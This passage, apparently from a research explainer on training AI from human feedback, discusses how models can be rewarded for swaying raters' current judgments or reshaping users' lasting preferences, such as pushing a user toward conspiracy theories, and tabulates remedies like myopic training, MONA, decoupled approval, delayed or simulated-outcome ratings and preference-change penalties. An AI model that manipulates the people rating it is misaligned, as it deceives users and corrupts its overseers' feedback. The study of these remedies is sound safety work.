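The necessary delay also depends on how long the effect lasts. Even two months would have been too short for the conversations about conspiracy theories, whose effect had not faded by then.

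The simulated outcomes in RLHS create less of this problem because evaluators learn about the future without living through it. Their tastes have little extra time to change, although the short wait also means that a good mood may not pass before they give their rating. The method's theory assumes that preferences stay fixed, and the shopping study assigned people their requirements, so neither shows what would happen if the advice changed what people wanted.

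Simulation could even help with changes to lasting preferences if it included them. Before any exposure, Bob could see that the recommendations would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he could reject them by his present standards. This would require an accurate forecast of how he would change, and the decision would again rest on his earlier preferences.

The table below shows which remedies remove the reward for each effect. Only the penalty on preference change also acts on side effects.

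| Remedy | Reward for swaying the current rating | Reward for changing preferences to raise later ratings | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic training, including MONA | Remains | Removed, unless MONA's approval anticipates the higher ratings | Loses useful strategies that the overseer can't foresee |
| Frozen preference model | Removed only if the model learned from unswayed judgments | Removed | Can hold people to old preferences |
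| Current-reward-function optimization | Removed only if the current function reflects unswayed judgments | Removed if preferences affect nothing else that earns reward | Some versions protect current preferences from change |
| Decoupled approval | Removed if reading a query doesn't sway its own rating | Removed | Fits persuasive text poorly |
| Path-specific objective | Removed if mood and beliefs count as delicate | Removed if lasting preferences count as delicate | Needs estimates of ratings that nobody gave |
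| Rating after a simulated outcome | Reduced where the outcome exposes a false belief | Not tested | Needs a realistic simulation |
| Rating after a real delay | Reduced as the effect fades | Can increase, even with one rating per reply | Slow, and lasting false beliefs may remain |
| Longer horizon | Reduced if later ratings reveal the harm, as with clickbait | Can increase | Hard to choose a safe length |
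| Penalty on preference change | Remains | Reduced or removed, depending on its size | Also discourages good changes |
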